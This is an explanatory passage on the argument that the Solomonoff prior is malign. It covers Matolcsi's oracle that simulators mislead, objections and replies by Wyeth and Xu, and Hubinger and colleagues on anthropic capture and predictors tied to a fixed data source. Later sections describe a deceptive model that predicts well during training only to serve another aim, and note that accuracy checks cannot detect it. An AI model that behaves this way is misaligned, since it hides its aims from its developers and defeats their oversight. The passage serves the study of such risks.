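David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) makes its argument without using the universal prior. In its example, humanity must either go to war with an alien civilisation or give in to it, and asks an oracle, an honest and extremely capable AI, whether humanity's president would approve of each choice ten years later. By ordinary reasoning, war is the better choice. But simulations that contain only the oracle and its data need little computing power, and there might be millions of them for each real crisis. If the oracle expects most simulators to share the aliens' values, it predicts that war will lead to disapproval, because that is what most of its copies would observe.

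This version requires equal or nearly equal weights for copies. Matolcsi uses the universal prior only to extend the argument to an infinite universe, where one can't compare numbers of copies.

If the oracle is right about how many copies exist, it's not obvious that anything has gone wrong. Wyeth used to think that if the evidence supports the simulation hypothesis, we should take it seriously too. He changed his mind partly because of a defect in Solomonoff induction. The universal prior doesn't assume that data goes to someone who makes predictions. Apart from differences in pointer length, it treats a stream of readings from inside a star or a cloud of dust as just as eligible. The ordinary explanation, that the data reached a computer on an inhabited planet, may therefore need a long description, and the simulation hypothesis a shorter one. A sensible person with the same data wouldn't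 make this mistake, because people know that their instruments send data to someone who makes predictions.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests that a form of Solomonoff induction that accounted for its own place in the world might remove this defect, but that "simulation warfare" would still be a problem. Matolcsi's oracle shows why correcting the prior may not be enough, since the oracle can be misled precisely because it reasons thoroughly about its own situation.

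Matolcsi finds two mistakes in how the humans use the oracle. First, they overlook that their position differs from the oracle's, because a simulation run with few resources would contain the oracle but not the farmers whose land the aliens take. Second, they ask for a probability when they should care about how much depends on the decision. Suppose that one copy of the decision in a thousand is real, but that the real one affects a million times as much as a simulated one. The real decision then counts for 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and the simulated ones together count for less than 1. Someone who weighs outcomes this way, as Armstrong and Dai recommend, can believe she is probably in a simulation and still act as if she weren't.

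That is a good answer for a person who makes her own decisions, but it doesn't correct the forecast. The engineer can't tell from the figure 0.28 that the instrument alone would have given 0.1. To get 0.1, she would have to ask what will happen if the data aren't simulated, and no prompt can specify that condition.

### What the simulators would have to do

The argument also works only if the simulators' world meets several demanding conditions, which Wyeth lists. It must be simple, yet produce intelligent life without anyone having written that life into the program. It must do so fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. Its inhabitants must have enormous computing power and care about what happens in worlds they can never visit. The predictor's world must also be computable, or they couldn't simulate it.

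They would also have to know which predictor matters and what data it receives. If this depends on small historical accidents, they would need an extremely accurate simulation of the predictor's whole civilisation. Xu accepts that the resources required might deter them, since they could use those resources for things they value at home. But he argues that the amount required is largely fixed, while the number of worlds they could influence is vast. This makes the effort worthwhile only if they don't have to start again for each world.

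The simulators also cannot see which part of their world a program would read out. The rule for reading it is separate from the laws they live under, so none of their experiments could reveal it. In the Game of Life, the simplest rule might read one particular cell from the first moment, long before anybody exists to control it. Xu answers that the simulators could send the same message through many likely places at once. He adds, following Christiano, that an ordinary program faces a similar difficulty, since a camera on Earth is also complicated to specify. The simulators therefore need only do better than programs that predict equally well.

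Another objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then turns hostile must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. Xu replies that the change need not be written into the program, because the simulators decide on it themselves. Xu is right about the motive, but this doesn't answer Wyeth's point that somebody has to specify when the change happens.

Simulators with opposite aims might also cancel one another out. Xu suggests that a single simple world could have most of the influence, or that a hundred equal rivals could agree to act with a 1 per cent chance each, so that usually at most one would push the forecast in any given case. Wyeth is less sure that they could coordinate, because inhabitants of computable worlds can't calculate the universal prior and would find it hard to reason about each other. None of these obstacles refutes the argument, but it works only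 if the simulators overcome all of them.

### Do real predictors resemble the universal prior?

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so the argument applies to real systems only if some approximation has the same problem. One commenter on Wyeth's post proposes limiting the length and running time of programs. Another notes that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe as an explanation, because simulating it takes so much computation. The limit would then also exclude a world whose inhabitants simulate ours in full. But the second commenter expects the search to find a more efficient predictor instead, plausibly one with a sane prior, and worries that this predictor might have aims of its own.

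Researchers have deliberately trained some networks to be closer to the ideal. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) describes earlier work in which a model trained on the output of a universal machine fed with random bits came to approximate Solomonoff induction. This shows that the universal prior has some relevance to machine learning. However, training data generated this way can come only from programs that produce output in a practical amount of time, and no civilisation will evolve inside such a program.

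Some evidence suggests that language models distinguish between more ordinary sources of text. Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI and then complete a sentence naming its author. The model gave the name Sophia at the beginning of the article but "an AI writer" at the end. It may have treated its own text as evidence of who wrote it, although Hubinger and colleagues note that its further training could also have biased it towards that answer. Naming an AI as the author of an article is very different from treating all one's data as the work of simulators in another world.

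Hubinger and colleagues worry about anthropic capture, yet they also say that a model trained on text gains little during training from understanding its own place in the world. A reader of the online version of their work pointed out the tension between these claims. Hubinger replied that such understanding does help, for example in predicting how developers select data, but less than it would help a system trained to act.

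The later sceptics and defenders largely agree that the practical danger is probably small. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior isn't malign "in practice", and Matolcsi thinks that none of this will probably matter in the real world in the intermediate term. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a page edited by Abram Demski and last updated in February 2026, collects variations on Christiano's argument. The variations discussed here rest on thought experiments and guessed program lengths.

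### A predictor with a fixed source

Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a predictor with a fixed, physical notion of where its data come from. A general inductor, in their terms, considers every process that might have produced the data and weights each one by how well it fits. A predictor with a fixed source would consider only physical processes of a certain kind, such as whatever appears on particular websites between 2015 and 2022, though it could still be uncertain about the details. In the case of the two sources, it would give the simulation no weight and forecast 0.1.

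Such a predictor cannot learn that its assumption is wrong. Suppose the next three symbols are all 1s. The instrument had one chance in a thousand of producing them, so the general inductor raises the other source's weight from 0.2 to about 0.996. The fixed predictor still gives a probability of 0.1 that the next symbol is a 1. We want this if the other source is a simulation, but not if it is a broken sensor. The list of permitted sources must therefore include every physical fault that might matter but exclude simulations.

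It is also hard to specify exactly what to exclude. A simulated world would contain websites with the same names and dates, so a description of the websites doesn't exclude the simulated ones. The predictor needs to represent the difference between a website and a simulation of one, but developers can't write that distinction directly into a trained network and would have to instill it indirectly.

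Training may not favour the result that Hubinger and colleagues want. They think the general inductor is probably the simplest kind of predictor, since it needs no built-in description of its data source. A deceptive model may also be simple. It has some other aim and predicts well during training only because this serves that aim, so it can work out a suitable notion of its data source when it needs one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the real data collection process as simple as possible, so that a correct description of it takes up little space in the network. This might help, but it conflicts with the careful filtering and labelling that make the data useful in other ways.

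Measuring accuracy can't show developers whether they have succeeded, because a general inductor and a predictor with a fixed source may agree on all the data collected so far and differ only at the moment a simulator would choose. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that developers would probably need interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally, to be confident about which sources the model represents.
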